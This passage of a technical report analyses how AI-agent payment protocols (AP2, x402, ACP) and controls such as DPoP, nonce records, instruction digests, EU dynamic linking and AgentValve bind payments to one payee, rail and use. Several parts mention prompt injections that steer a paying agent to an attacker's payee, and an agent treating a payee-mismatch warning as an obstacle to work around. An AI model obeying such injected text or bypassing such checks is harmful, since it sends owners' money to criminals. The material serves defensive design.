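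RFC 9449 defines the other method, DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession). For each request, the client uses its private key to sign a small proof containing the web address, the type of request, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the access token. Someone who steals the token cannot make a new proof, and a proof made for one address does not work at another.

A thief who copies the DPoP proof along with the token can still replay both at the same address. To stop this, the server has to store each proof's identifier for as long as it would accept the proof, which is again consume-once enforcement. DPoP also doesn't cover the request body, so if the amount and payee are there, an attacker who can alter the request could change them without invalidating the proof, unless something else protects them.

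An attacker who controls the client can also prepare proofs in advance by signing future times. In the IETF standard's example, a bank employee creates proofs on a bank computer and uses them later elsewhere. The server can prevent this by requiring an unpredictable value that it issues shortly before the request. The standard calls this value a nonce, although clients may use it more than once.

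| Control | Replay it stops | Replay it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Short expiry | Use of an old copy | Any number of copies before expiry |
| Mutual TLS | Use by a thief without the client's private key | Repeats by the client itself, or by an attacker who controls it |
| DPoP without a record of proofs | Use of a stolen token without a proof, or of a proof at another address | A copied token and proof at the same address |
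| Consume-once record | A second use wherever servers share the record | A thief's first use, a new token for the same invoice, or use at a processor with a separate record |

### A runtime verifier for AP2

A team at eBay combined a consume-once record with a check on where each mandate may be used. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, placed a verifier between the agent and the merchant or payment company. For every request, it does the following:

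1. It checks the mandate's signature.
2. It rejects the mandate if its timestamp is older than the validity window, which the researchers set at 60 seconds.
3. It computes a hash of the request's context and compares it with the hash inside the signed mandate.
4. It claims the mandate's nonce with SetNX, short for "set if not exists", an indivisible operation that succeeds only for the first request. The nonce stays on record for the length of the window.
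5. It forwards the request. A failure at any earlier step ends in rejection.

The minimal version of the context hash covers the task, the agent, the merchant and the permitted scope:

`context hash = SHA-256(task ID ‖ agent ID ‖ merchant ID ‖ scope)`

If the verifier checks the context before the nonce, it rejects a mandate presented to the wrong merchant without using up the nonce. The right merchant can still use the mandate.

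Lan and colleagues simulated three kinds of attack on a mock merchant and ran the verifier with each check switched on or off:

| Checks in use | Replay in the same context | Replay in another context | Redirection to another context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature and expiry only | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Plus nonce | Blocked | Passes | Passes |
| Plus context hash | Passes | Blocked | Blocked |
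| Plus both | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

A nonce check lets through a replay in another context only if the attacker presents the mandate there before the right merchant uses it, or if the contexts keep separate records. Otherwise, a shared record would show that the mandate had already been used.

The full verifier intercepted 100 per cent of the attacks. The baseline intercepted none because the researchers built it without either check, which, on their reading, AP2 did not require. The comparison shows what the two checks do, but not how often real AP2 systems fail, because a real merchant or processor may already have its own checks.

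The average delay was about 3.8 milliseconds at 10,000 transactions a second. In a separate breakdown, checking the signature took about 2.5 milliseconds, the nonce record 1.0 and the context hash 0.2. A payment system has to check signatures anyway, so the nonce record and context hash add only about 1.2 milliseconds.

The memory estimate is less well supported. The storage test lasted only ten seconds, so at 10,000 transactions a second it could have recorded at most 100,000 nonces, which took up about 12 megabytes. A full 60-second window at that rate would hold 600,000 nonces and need about 72 megabytes. That is still a small amount of memory, but more than the paper's estimate of "several megabytes".

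The published algorithm also leaves two timing gaps. It rejects old timestamps but not future ones, so a mandate dated an hour ahead would stay valid long after its nonce had left the record. The researchers suggest allowing five seconds for differences between clocks. If an operator accepts mandates for 65 seconds but keeps nonces for 60, a mandate used as soon as it was signed can work again in the last five seconds. Keeping the nonce until the mandate can no longer pass the age check closes both gaps.

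The verifier has no pending state either. It consumes the nonce before it forwards the request, so if the merchant's system crashes after that, the verifier rejects the agent's retry as "Replay Detected" whether or not the firm has paid. The merchant would need a separate way to look up the first attempt.

### APEX and ReplayGuard

Two other prototypes keep their records on opposite sides of the transaction. *APEX* (Uddin, Mouzam and colleagues, 2026) adapts the "402 Payment Required" exchange to a simulated version of India's UPI and puts the record on the seller's server. ReplayGuard, part of a security add-on for x402 described in *Hardening x402* (Stantchev, 2026), runs on the payer's side.

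| | APEX | ReplayGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Where the record is | Seller's database | Payer's software |
| What it records | The state of each payment reference | A fingerprint of each outgoing payment, for a limited time |
| What it refuses | A second use of an access token | A second payment with the same fingerprint |
| After a restart | The record survives | The default version, held in memory, starts empty |
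| Replay test | 20 of 20 attempts blocked | None reported |

In APEX, each payment reference moves through four states: challenged, initiated, settled and consumed. The server changes states inside database transactions that lock out other writers, so two requests cannot both consume one token. The server also issues the payment references. If a client retries a settled payment, the server returns the original token if the idempotency key is the same and refuses the request if the key is different. A client therefore cannot pay twice for one reference by changing the key, although it could still start again with a new reference.

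The 20 blocked replays show that the basic rule works when a client uses a token and then tries it again. Uddin and colleagues do not describe a test in which copies of a token arrive at the same time, which is harder to handle. Their expiry test used only valid tokens, so it confirmed that the server accepts those but not that it rejects expired ones.

APEX also consumes the token before the buyer receives the data. If the connection drops between those two steps, the buyer has paid and the retry looks like a replay. The simulation also didn't include a real payment provider that could fail to respond, so the "initiated" state never had to serve as a pending state. The researchers leave that to future work.

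ReplayGuard computes a payment's fingerprint with a secret key and blocks the payment if the same fingerprint is already on record. It runs in the payer's software, so it can catch an agent that is about to send the same payment twice, but it can't stop a thief who submits a copied token directly to a facilitator. For fixed-price USDC payments, the USDC contract already prevents such a theft from debiting the payer a second time, although Stantchev describes it as a way to do so.

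How well ReplayGuard handles honest retries depends on what its fingerprint includes. If the fingerprint includes a nonce that changes with each attempt, ReplayGuard treats a newly signed payment for the same invoice as new and lets it through. Without the nonce, ReplayGuard can catch that duplicate, but it may also block an agent that wants to buy the same weather reading twice within a few minutes. An invoice number would distinguish the two cases, but many small x402 purchases have none.

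A payer that runs several copies of its agent can keep the fingerprints in a shared database. If that database does not respond in time, ReplayGuard falls back to each copy's own memory. The copies then no longer share a record, so two of them can send the same payment. The database is most likely to be slow when many agents are paying at once. Stantchev presents the fallback as the safe choice because the guard stays on. The paper's experiments do not show how often duplicate payments would happen, because they test only the add-on's filter for personal data.

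## How is an authorisation tied to one recipient and one rail?

A consume-once record ensures that a payment is sent only once, but that payment can still go to the wrong payee or over the wrong rail. To prevent this, the authorisation has to name the payee and the rail, and some component has to compare both with the actual payment before the money moves. European banks already do part of this for payments that a person approves.

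### Dynamic linking in EU law

When someone in the EU pays online, their bank or card issuer normally has to apply strong customer authentication, which combines two independent proofs of identity, such as a phone and a fingerprint. For these remote payments, Regulation 2018/389 adds a requirement called dynamic linking. Article 5, in the chapter *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, sets four conditions:

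- The payer sees the amount and the payee.
- The authentication code is specific to that amount and payee.
- The bank accepts the code only for the original amount and payee.
- Any change to either one makes the code invalid.

Suppose the firm's treasurer approves 150.00 EUR to vendor-441 on a phone. If malware or the agent then changes the payee, the authentication code no longer matches the payment and the bank must refuse it.

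The regulation does not require a particular technology. Its recitals (Official Journal of the European Union, 2018) mention one-time passwords and digital signatures as possible methods. The EBA, the EU's banking regulator, adds that the payer's device does not have to compute the code.

It is less obvious how much of the payee's identity the code must include. EBA's *Definition of payee for dynamic linking* records a question about whether a "meaningful part" of the identifier is enough. If a bank used only the last four digits of the account number, about one account in 10,000 would match by chance, so a criminal with access to many accounts might find one that matches.

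Batches have a different weakness. The EBA explains that the code for a batch has to match the total amount and the specific payees. If a payroll file pays 1,200 EUR to one worker and 3,000 EUR to another, a code that meets only this minimum would still match after the two amounts were swapped, because the total and the payees would be the same.

Dynamic linking protects much less when an agent pays alone. Article 5 applies only when the bank uses strong authentication, and the regulation exempts several kinds of payment that suit agents. These include remote payments of up to 30 EUR (within cumulative limits), payments to payees on a trusted list held at the bank, and payments through corporate systems that the supervisor considers equally secure. The invoice from vendor-441 is too large for the first exemption, but either of the others could let the agent pay it without a code.

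Even when a person approves the payment, the code doesn't have to cover the rail or the invoice. The code also doesn't help if the payee was false from the start, because the treasurer then approves the criminal's account and the code matches it. When an agent signs a stablecoin transfer with its own key, no bank is involved that could check a code.

The EU is replacing the law behind these rules with a new Payment Services Regulation. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council adopted its position on 29 October by 27 votes to 0, and that Parliament still had to vote before the text could become law. Finologee, a payments software company, expects most of the regulation to apply 21 months after it enters into force, so the current rules will probably last until late 2028.

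According to PwC's *EU's new payments framework* (2026), the regulation will govern strong authentication directly, and most of the technical standards are due 12 to 18 months after it enters into force. The details of dynamic linking will depend on those standards. The clearer change for recipient substitution is a stricter check of payees' names, described below.

### The instruction digest

An instruction digest applies the same idea to every important field of a payment, and it works without a person present. It takes three steps:

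1. The component that approves the payment writes its fields in a standard form, such as `vendor-441 | 150.00 | EUR | SEPA_INSTANT | invoice-pay`.
2. It hashes that text to get a digest, D1, and includes D1 in a signed authorisation.
3. Just before the money moves, the settlement point writes the live payment in the same form, hashes it and compares the result with D1.

The comparison has to use the live payment, because a copy saved at approval would always match what was approved. The table shows what happens if something changes after the firm approves the payment.

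| Change after approval | Digest of the live payment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | D1 | The payment goes through |
| The payee becomes attacker-992 | D2 | The settlement point refuses |
| The rail becomes a card network | D3 | The settlement point refuses |
| The same payment goes to another processor | D1 | The digest matches, so a separate check has to stop it |

The last row differs because the processor is not one of the payment's fields. Das, whose draft standard supplies the 150.00 EUR example, solves this by naming one settlement point in the authorisation. A second processor then refuses the payment because the authorisation names a different one. This works only if the second processor checks such authorisations, because one that accepts ordinary payment requests would make the payment.

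A digest can also block a legitimate payment. The texts "150" and "150.00" have different hashes, so if the agent's software writes one and the bank writes the other, the hashes won't match at the settlement point even though nobody has changed the amount. Das recommends a fixed number of decimal places for each currency, such as two for the euro and none for the yen.

Systems that follow the rest of the draft can still make this error. Das recommends storing amounts as text to avoid rounding errors, and the draft's data format accepts both "150" and "150.00". The draft also allows JCS, a standard way of writing structured data before hashing. JCS puts the fields in a fixed order but does not change text values, so two systems could both use it and still compute different digests for the same payment.

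Leaving a field out creates the opposite problem, because a changed payment can then match. Das allows implementers to omit the free-text payment reference if they disclose this, but not to omit the payee's account silently. Yet the data format requires only a payee identifier and makes the account optional. A digest that covers only the label "vendor-441" would stay the same if the supplier's bank details changed. To prevent this, the firm has to look up the account before approval and include it in the hashed text.

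### A draft standard for checking payments at settlement

*A Signed Instruction Is Not Settlement* builds a full payment process around the digest. Das observes that existing controls approve a sender or a category of payments. An access token shows that a program may use a bank's payment interface, and a supplier list shows whom the firm pays, but neither shows that a particular payment may be made now.

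In the draft, an agent's instruction has no effect by itself. A protected component, separate from the agent, checks it against the mandate, the limits and any lists of blocked payees. If the payment passes, the component stores a record of its decision and issues an authority to settle. In the worked example, the authority is valid for ten seconds. It names the amount, currency, payee, rail and settlement point, and includes the digest and a nonce.

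The settlement point then compares the authority with the live payment, marks it as used and releases the money. It must not pay if any check fails or times out. When an agent starts the payment through a software tool, Das requires another check before the tool runs. Both checks are needed because the one at the tool would miss a bug in the tool's code, and the one at settlement would miss a direct request to a processor by another route.

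The first version lists 15 threats, and Das's revision adds the control and remaining risk for each. The table groups the threats.

| Threat | Control | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen access token | The token alone cannot release money | An attacker who also subverts the approval checks |
| Stolen agent account, or one agent using another's authority | The authority names the agent | An attacker who controls that agent, or agents that share credentials |
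| False invoice or change-of-bank email | Payee in the digest, plus a risk check | Deception before the instruction exists |
| Changed amount, payee or rail | Comparison of digests | Faulty formatting, a stolen signing key, or a settlement point that skips the rail |
| Replay at a second processor, or an old idempotency key with new contents | Single-use authority for one settlement point | Records shared incorrectly, or software that trusts the key alone |
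| Mandate used for another purpose | Purpose in the digest | Tampering with the mandate's rules |
| Extra row in a payroll file | A digest for each row | No rules yet for batches that settle only in part |
| Only one half of a currency exchange settles | A link between the two halves | No method yet for settling both together |
| Outdated list of risky payees | The list's version number in the authority | Tampering with the source of version numbers |
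| Second approver bypassed through a programming interface | The protected component requires both approvals | A configuration that treats the interface as already approved |
| Refund authority used for a new charge | Type of operation in the authority | An operation labelled wrongly at the start |

A digest for each row would also catch the swapped salaries that a code for the whole batch can miss.

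The draft's sample code has a version of the rail problem in the table. At settlement, the code checks the amount, currency and payee against the authority, but not the rail. The digest covers the rail, but the code compares the live digest with the one in the instruction record instead of the one in the signed authority. If an attacker could supply a false instruction record that matched a changed payment, software that copied this code literally could accept a different rail. Das's written procedure does require a comparison with the authority, so an implementer could fix the code by adding that check.

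According to the revision, the design offers no protection if someone steals the protected component's signing key, if the operator of the settlement point is dishonest, or if a person approves a fraudulent payee. It also does not address attacks that overload the system. That omission matters more in the revision, which requires the system to lock the nonce, quota or other affected state after a refusal, whereas the first version made locking the nonce optional. An attacker who can trigger refusals might therefore block honest payments that depend on the same quota.

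#### Pre-approved limits for fast payments

A full check of a new payee could take too long for an instant transfer, so Das allows the protected component to approve a range of payments in advance. In the draft's example, the range covers one account, SEPA Instant, euros, a set of known payees, invoices only, and up to 500.00 EUR per payment until a stated time. The 150.00 EUR payment to vendor-441 is within the range if vendor-441 is in the set. A payment of 5,000.00 EUR, or one to a new payee, needs a full check.

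Pre-approval speeds up the policy checks, but the settlement point still has to compare the digest and consume the authority for every payment. The example sets no limit on the total, so an agent that receives false invoices from a listed supplier could make many payments just under 500.00 EUR unless the firm also sets a daily or monthly budget.

#### Standing and evidence

Das is an independent inventor and the draft's only author. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft to the IETF, and submission does not imply the organisation's approval. No IETF working group has taken on the draft, and the September revision expires in March 2027 unless a newer version replaces it.

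Das expects the checks to add 1 to 10 milliseconds to a pre-approved payment and tens to hundreds of milliseconds to one that requires a full check, excluding any time a person needs. These are targets, and Das reports no trial at a bank or processor. The lower target looks plausible because the eBay team's verifier for AP2 did similar checks within that time in a simulation. The simulation did not include a bank's own systems, which could be harder to change.

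Das suggests that a bank begin with one payment interface used by a new agent and measure mismatches, replay attempts and delay there. A processor could accept the authority in an optional header and handle requests without the header as it does today. This would make adoption easier, but an attacker who controls the agent could leave out the header, so the processor would have to require it for every account an agent can use.

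Licensing could also slow adoption, because the draft's ideas are associated with an international patent application and commercial users may need a licence. Das promises fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms if the IETF turns the draft into a standard.

### Tying an x402 payment to one request

The signature on an x402 payment leaves out the item being bought, so a buyer can take a different one at the same price. Ling and colleagues propose adding a hash of the web request to the signed data:

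`signature = Sign(payee, amount, nonce, expiry, H(method ‖ address ‖ body))`

A request's method is its type, its address identifies the resource, and its body contains any data the buyer sends. The seller's server hashes the request it receives and compares the result with the signed hash. If a buyer signs for one weather reading and requests another, the hashes differ. The check no longer depends on an unsigned label that the buyer can edit.

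Ling and colleagues left this proposal out of their defence tests because it requires a change to the protocol. Their 500 trials, in which no attack succeeded, therefore tested only their other defences and provide no evidence about request hashes.

USDC's current contract checks the signature against a fixed list of fields and would reject a signature over a longer list, so x402 would need a new contract or a second signature for the seller to check. Alternatively, the buyer could compute the nonce from the request hash and a random value. The contract accepts any unused 32-byte nonce, and the seller could recompute the nonce if the buyer also sent the random value. The seller would still have to make this check, because the contract has no access to the web request.

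Request hashes can also produce false mismatches, as comparing "150" with "150.00" does. A gateway between buyer and seller may reorder the parts of a web address or reformat the body, which changes the hash although the buyer still wants the same item. The address and body also need a clear boundary between them. If software just joins them, the address `/item/1` with the body `23` gives the same text, and so the same hash, as `/item/12` with the body `3`. Some services use a header to choose what to deliver, and the proposed hash does not cover that header.

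An exact copy of the whole request still has the right hash, so the seller must also keep a record that ensures each authorisation is used only once. The hash also doesn't protect a payer whose agent has accepted an attacker's address, because the signature then ties the payment to that address.

#### Transfers that only the payee can submit

x402 settles fixed-price payments with `transferWithAuthorization`, which anyone can call, so an outsider who copies a payment can settle it early. The same token standard also has `receiveWithAuthorization`, which only the payee can call. The two functions use different signed message types, so an outsider cannot use a signature made for `receiveWithAuthorization` to call `transferWithAuthorization`.

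The payee-only function would stop the outsider, but it would also stop facilitators from submitting payments for sellers, because they are not the payee. Each seller would have to submit transfers from its own account and pay the network fee, which can exceed the price of a very small purchase. The facilitator could become the payee and pass the money on, but it would then hold customers' funds, and the signature would no longer name the seller. Ling and colleagues note that technical writers have treated the choice as a trade-off between flexibility and protection from outsiders.

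Even with the payee-only function, a dishonest buyer can get several deliveries for one payment if the seller delivers before settlement. The payer also has no protection against a dishonest payee, who is the only party allowed to submit the transfer.

### Approved payees and name checks

A digest detects changes made after approval, so the firm needs another way to recognise a bad payee before approval. The simplest is an allowlist, a list of payees that the agent may pay. If ordinary software enforces the list outside the language model, an injected instruction to pay attacker-992 fails even if it convinces the agent.

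An allowlist doesn't specify which approved payee should receive a particular payment. As Das points out, an agent allowed to pay approved suppliers can still pick the wrong supplier or the wrong invoice total. Each entry should contain the account and the permitted rail as well as a name. For x402, the entry would need the seller's blockchain address, but some sellers change that address with every request.

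The list becomes a target because a false entry affects every later payment. EU banks must apply strong authentication when a customer adds a payee to a trusted list held at the bank. The firm can follow the same rule for its own list by requiring a person to approve each new entry and confirm it using contact details the firm already had, not those in the message requesting the change.

A payer's bank can check a new payee by sending the name and account number to the payee's bank, which reports whether they match, nearly match or differ. According to Binar's *PSD3 PSR end of PSD2 era*, the duty to make this check for instant euro transfers dates from October 2025, and the payer is warned within seconds. At present the payer can continue after the warning. An agent might also continue if its software treats the warning as an error to work around.

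The new Payment Services Regulation would make the check stricter. Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published* explains that it extends the check to credit transfers that the instant payments law does not cover, and entitles payers to refunds or compensation in some cases where a bank fails to verify the payee. Banks would also have to decline payments when the name and account do not match, according to RegTech Analyst's *New EU deal strengthens protections for payment users*. This would take the decision away from the agent. Finologee expects these provisions to apply 27 months after the regulation enters into force, six months later than most other provisions.

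A match shows only that the name and account belong together. If a false invoice gives the firm's agent a new company name and that company's real account, the check succeeds and the criminal receives the money. To catch this, the firm has to take the name from its own supplier records. Firms can also opt out of the check when they submit payments in batches, which is how many companies pay their invoices. The check does not cover card payments or blockchain addresses.

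### When sellers are anonymous accounts

Many sellers that agents find on blockchains have no verified name and no earlier dealings with the buyer. Ratings are a poor substitute, because one person can create thousands of accounts that give each other high ratings. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) cites a study of agent registries on three blockchains, which found that raising a typical seller's rating above a common trust threshold cost between 0.3 and 5.5 US cents.

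AgentValve limits how much money buyers can have at risk with such sellers at any one time. Each agent extends a fixed amount of trust to other agents, measured in money. A buyer can pay a stranger only if a chain of these links, or several chains together, can carry the full amount. The payment then proceeds as follows:

1. The buyer finds a suitable chain and submits it with the payment.
2. A contract on the blockchain checks the chain, transfers the money and reserves the same amount of trust on every link.
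3. If the buyer reports good service, the contract releases the reserved trust and adds a direct link from buyer to seller worth the amount paid.
4. If the buyer reports bad service, the reserved trust disappears for good. If the buyer gives a neutral report or none before the deadline, the contract releases it without adding a new link.

All payments from honest buyers to dishonest sellers have to cross links between the two groups. Zhang and colleagues therefore prove this limit:

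`money at risk ≤ total trust that honest agents extend to dishonest ones`

If only two such links exist, each worth 10 dollars, honest buyers can have at most 20 dollars at risk at once. The attacker can create thousands of accounts and give them unlimited trust in each other, but the limit stays at 20 dollars.

In tests with up to 10,000 fake identities, exposure under AgentValve stayed at the limit. Under two simple rating systems, it rose in proportion to the number of identities, up to 10,000-fold. The researchers designed those rating systems with no defence against fake accounts, so the comparison confirms how the limit works but can't be used to estimate how much real fraud it would prevent.

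The limit also blocks many honest payments. The researchers built a network of 1,055 agents from real Ethereum transactions and tried 100 payments between them. With generous limits on the length and number of chains, AgentValve allowed only 50. Of the other 50, 44 would have failed under any limits because the network did not contain enough trust. In a denser artificial network, AgentValve allowed nearly all payments, so it may work better in a mature market than in the current one.

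Approving a payment with AgentValve could also cost more than a typical x402 purchase, which is small. Over a single direct link, approval costs about 4 to 21 US cents at the Ethereum prices used in the study, roughly three times the cost of an ordinary token transfer.

Zhang and colleagues point out that the limit applies at any one moment, and that losses can add up over time. If a buyer doesn't notice bad service before the deadline, the contract releases the trust and the seller can cheat again. Good reports also increase the amount buyers can have at risk, so a patient criminal could deliver honestly on small orders before cheating on larger ones. A malicious buyer can also tie up other agents' trust until the deadline.

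The limit does not ensure that the money reaches the intended seller. If an attacker steers an agent to the wrong seller and the chain of trust can carry the payment, AgentValve lets it through.

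## What do current agent payment protocols bind, and what do they leave open?

Published protocols fix the payee and the amount fairly firmly. They are weaker on what the money buys and on whether an authorisation works only once. The table compares three kinds of authorisation:

- an AP2 mandate for a finished order
- a card token under the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), a standard from OpenAI and Stripe for buying through AI agents
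- an x402 payment in USDC at a fixed price

Under ACP, a payment company issues the token. The table uses the one from Adyen, a Dutch payment processor, as described in its *Agentic Payments integration with ACP checkout flow*.

| | AP2 v0.2, closed payment mandate | ACP token from Adyen | x402, fixed price in USDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payee | A named merchant | One merchant account | One blockchain address |
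| Amount | Exact | Up to a maximum, in one currency | Exact |
| Rail | A payment instrument, whose type implies the rail | Card, charged through Adyen | One token contract on one blockchain |
| Purchase | Hash of the merchant's signed checkout | A checkout session, but not its contents | Not in the signature |
| Agent's key | Required if the owner is absent | Documentation does not mention one | The paying wallet's key signs |
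| Single use | Agent must not overlap mandates; payment companies may reject overlaps | Marked "one_time"; documentation does not say whether Adyen refuses a second charge | Token contract enforces it for the transfer; sellers must enforce it for deliveries |
| Who checks | Merchant, credential provider, any card network involved, and processor | Adyen | Facilitator or seller, then the token contract |

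The table does not cover Stripe's Shared Payment Tokens, Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, Mastercard Agent Pay or American Express's single-use credentials, so it gives no evidence about their protections. It also omits the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), which can work with any payment network, according to MPP's *Protocol overview*. MPP's core rules are in a draft web standard by Ryan and colleagues, IETF's *Payment Auth Scheme* (2026). The June version of the draft expires on 21 December unless a newer one replaces it.

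### How AP2 links the order to the payment

AP2's closed checkout and payment mandates both contain a hash of the merchant's signed checkout, so a verifier can reject either one if it arrives with a different order.

If a thief copies the firm's payment mandate for the invoice from vendor-441 and attaches it to a different order, the processor should refuse it because that order has a different hash. If vendor-441 raises the price after approval, its signed checkout no longer matches the approved one. AP2 requires the merchant to compare the hash with the latest checkout.

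AP2's *Implementation Considerations* recommends hashing the encoded text exactly as sent. This avoids mismatched hashes when two systems write the same amount as "150" and "150.00", but each party has to keep the original text in case of a dispute. When AP2 runs inside the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a shopping protocol it was designed to fit, UCP's *AP2 Mandates* also requires the checkout mandate to contain the merchant's signature.

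A matching hash shows that both mandates concern the same order, but not that the payment equals the order's total. AP2's verification steps don't separately compare the two amounts. The credential provider can't compare them from the payment mandate alone, because the mandate contains only a hash of the order. The merchant and its processor have to check that the amounts agree, and may need to convert units first. In AP2's samples, the same pair of shoes is listed at `199.0` in the checkout and `19900`, in cents, in the payment mandate.

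AP2 leaves open how the processor confirms that a payment credential belongs to the order, but suggests putting the closed payment mandate inside the credential. Every AP2 check must run in deterministic code. A merchant may delegate its own checks to its processor, which saves work, but one bug could then defeat both sets of checks.

The bank that issued the card makes the final decision on a card payment, and AP2 does not change how it decides, as Aviv and colleagues point out. Merchants, card issuers and networks do not routinely exchange details of what a consumer authorised an agent to buy, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). An issuer might therefore approve a payment without seeing the limits in the mandate. EMVCo, which maintains the technical standards for payment cards, has published a draft framework for sharing this information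 and is asking for feedback.

A bank transfer could also move the payment ahead of the merchant's check. With a card, the merchant checks the order and then starts the payment, but for a transfer the credential provider may send the money itself and give the merchant a confirmation. If vendor-441 then found that the checkout mandate did not match its invoice, the firm would already have paid and would need a refund.

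### Limits on payees, amounts and repeat payments

An open payment mandate can fix a value outright, such as the payee, or set limits on it. A verifier handles both in three steps, described in AP2:

1. It checks the chain of signatures from the owner's open mandate to the agent's closed one.
2. It confirms that any value fixed in the open mandate is unchanged in the closed one.
3. It tests the closed mandate against every limit. A limit it does not recognise counts as failed.

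The last rule makes it safe to add new limits. AP2 lets implementers define their own, so the firm's wallet could add one that allows only SEPA Instant. A verifier that does not support this limit would reject the payment rather than ignore the limit.

AP2's payee rule requires the merchant in the closed mandate to be on the list of allowed merchants, but it does not specify how to compare entries with different fields. The sample list gives each merchant's name and website, while the sample closed mandate adds an identifier. Requiring every field to match would reject an honest merchant, but comparing only names would accept another business with the same name.

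AP2 lets the agent withhold parts of a mandate to protect the owner's privacy, but the agent cannot remove a merchant restriction by hiding the list of allowed merchants. AP2's *Checkout Mandate* states that the restriction is not met if the agent reveals none of them.

Some limits require a record of earlier payments. An owner could authorise monthly payments, at most twelve of them, with a total budget of 1,000 dollars. For each request, the verifier has to test:

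`amount already approved + this payment ≤ budget`

AP2 requires this calculation but does not specify a shared record. If the mandate allowed a card from one credential provider and a bank account from another, each provider might count only its own payments, and a budget of 1,000 dollars could then permit 2,000 dollars of spending.

AP2's limit on the number of payments is also ambiguous. The verifier accepts a payment if the maximum is greater than or equal to the "current occurrences". If the verifier counts only earlier payments, a limit of twelve would allow a thirteenth.

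The budget and the payment amounts also use different units. The example budget is `1000.00` dollars, while payment amounts are in whole cents. A verifier that compared the two numbers directly would reject a first payment of 199 dollars, because 19,900 is greater than 1,000. This error would block honest payments rather than allow excessive ones.

### Two orders under one open mandate

The limits alone do not prevent an agent from using one open mandate for two orders. Suppose the firm authorises one payment of up to 150.00 EUR to vendor-441 and the agent prepares two different orders for 150.00 EUR each. The closed mandate for each order has the right payee, an allowed amount and a correct hash of that order. Both closed mandates also contain a hash of the same open mandate, but a verifier can detect the reuse only if it has seen both.

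The main safeguard is AP2's rule that the agent must wait for a rejection receipt before retrying. The agent's software must also protect these receipts from its language model, so that injected text cannot change a success into a rejection.

AP2's documents differ on which part of the agent should enforce the rule. The security guidance assigns it to the "non-deterministic portion" of the shopping agent, which would be the language model. The implementation guidance suggests having deterministic code check each closed mandate before the agent's key signs it. The second approach is safer because a model misled by a false instruction cannot then get a second signature just by requesting one.

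The rule also conflicts with repeat payments. If a monthly payment succeeds, the agent never receives a rejection, so the rule, read literally, would forbid the next month's payment even though the owner authorised it. Aviv and colleagues interpret v0.2 as allowing reuse only if the recurrence and budget limits permit it. The specification needs to state that exception clearly.

A rejection receipt may not prevent a double charge either. A dishonest merchant could reject the checkout mandate but keep the payment token, then ask the agent to try again. If the agent released a second token while the first still worked, the merchant could charge both. The credential provider can prevent this by cancelling the first token before issuing another, which AP2 permits but does not require.

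For firmer protection, a credential provider could record the hash of each open mandate and refuse a second use unless the mandate allowed repeat payments. If several providers were involved, they would again need a shared record. AP2 does not yet support splitting one open checkout mandate across several orders, and its documentation warns that any future support would have to prevent duplicates.

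### What changed between v0.1 and v0.2

Some criticism of AP2 applies only to its first version, v0.1, released in 2025. That version had an intent mandate, a cart mandate and a payment mandate, and its first implementation covered purchases made while the owner was present. For purchases made while the owner was absent, the design had the owner sign a plain-language description of the task, and the merchant then decided whether the description was clear enough to act on.

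Version 0.2, released in April 2026, replaced these documents with the open and closed mandates. Code can test a maximum price or a list of merchants, but a description such as "close to the main stage" requires judgement. The v0.1 text listed several unsolved risks, most of which v0.2 partly addresses.

| Risk named in v0.1 | Response in v0.2 | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Matching a mandate to the right merchant | Required payee and a hash of the merchant's checkout | Another party still has to look up the payee's account |
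| Payment tokens created long before use | The provider releases a token only after checking the final mandate | Expiry of the closed mandate is optional |
| Provider relies on the agent to vouch for the merchant | The owner can sign a list of allowed payees | The owner may leave the list out |
| Uncertainty about which agent is acting | The open mandate contains the agent's key | The key does not show why the agent chose to pay |

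The eBay team's replay attacks and Debi and colleagues' prompt injections both concerned AP2 v0.1. Cloud Security Alliance's *Secure Use of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)*, which warned of forged mandates and of pressure on agents, also concerned that version. The replay results do not show that a correctly implemented v0.2 system has the same flaw, since v0.2 added defences against replay. The prompt injections remain relevant because v0.2 limits the loss they cause but does not prevent the injections themselves.

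AP2's version labels only partly protect against a return to the older v0.1 rules. Each mandate's type label ends in a version number, and software must match the whole label. The schema tables in the same documentation omit the number, so a developer who followed them literally would reject valid mandates. Exact matching also cannot protect an agent that supports both versions and lets another party choose v0.1.

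AP2 allows either the owner to sign a mandate with a credential from an outside issuer, or the company that provides the agent to sign with its own key after obtaining the owner's consent. In the second case, the company must keep its key away from the agent, and everyone who accepts the mandate has to trust that the company asked the owner properly.

The FIDO Alliance now oversees further work on AP2. The alliance says its payments group, chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa, is building on AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent. Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, says AP2 defines how an owner gives consent to an agent, and Verifiable Intent defines how others check the evidence of that consent.

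### What x402 leaves to facilitators and sellers

x402 has fewer parties, and more of its rules depend on the token contract. A copy of the specification, x402repo's *Exact Scheme*, lists seven checks for a fixed-price payment. The facilitator has to confirm that:

1. the signature is valid
2. the buyer has enough money
3. the signed amount covers the price
4. the payment is within its time limits
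5. the nonce is unused
6. the token contract and blockchain are the agreed ones
7. a trial run of the transfer succeeds

No step on the list checks that the money is going to the seller. A signed transfer to another address could pass all seven steps, since the trial run tests only whether the transfer would work. In practice, all but one of the facilitators that Wang and colleagues tested went beyond the list by matching payments with the seller's terms.

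The amount check rejects a payment that is too small but not one that is too large, and the contract then transfers the full signed amount. A buyer's agent that misplaces a decimal point can therefore overpay a seller even though every check succeeds.

Avalanche advises sellers to verify the exact address of the token contract, because an attacker might pay with a worthless token whose address looks similar. It also recommends limiting how often each address can send requests.

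x402 has an idempotency extension, called a payment identifier, that could help with honest retries. Another extension lets sellers sign their offers and receipts, which could help a buyer prove what a seller promised. x402's *Extensions Overview* describes all extensions as optional, so an agent can't assume that a seller recognises the identifier on a retry.

The core protocol also lacks a standard way to track a payment's progress. IETF's *x402-lifecycle-fsm* (2026), an Internet-Draft, notes that x402 defines three messages but no required states before and after them. One library may therefore treat a payment as complete while another is still waiting for the blockchain. The draft proposed a common set of states, but that version was due to expire on 26 November.

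### What a merchant-scoped card token still allows

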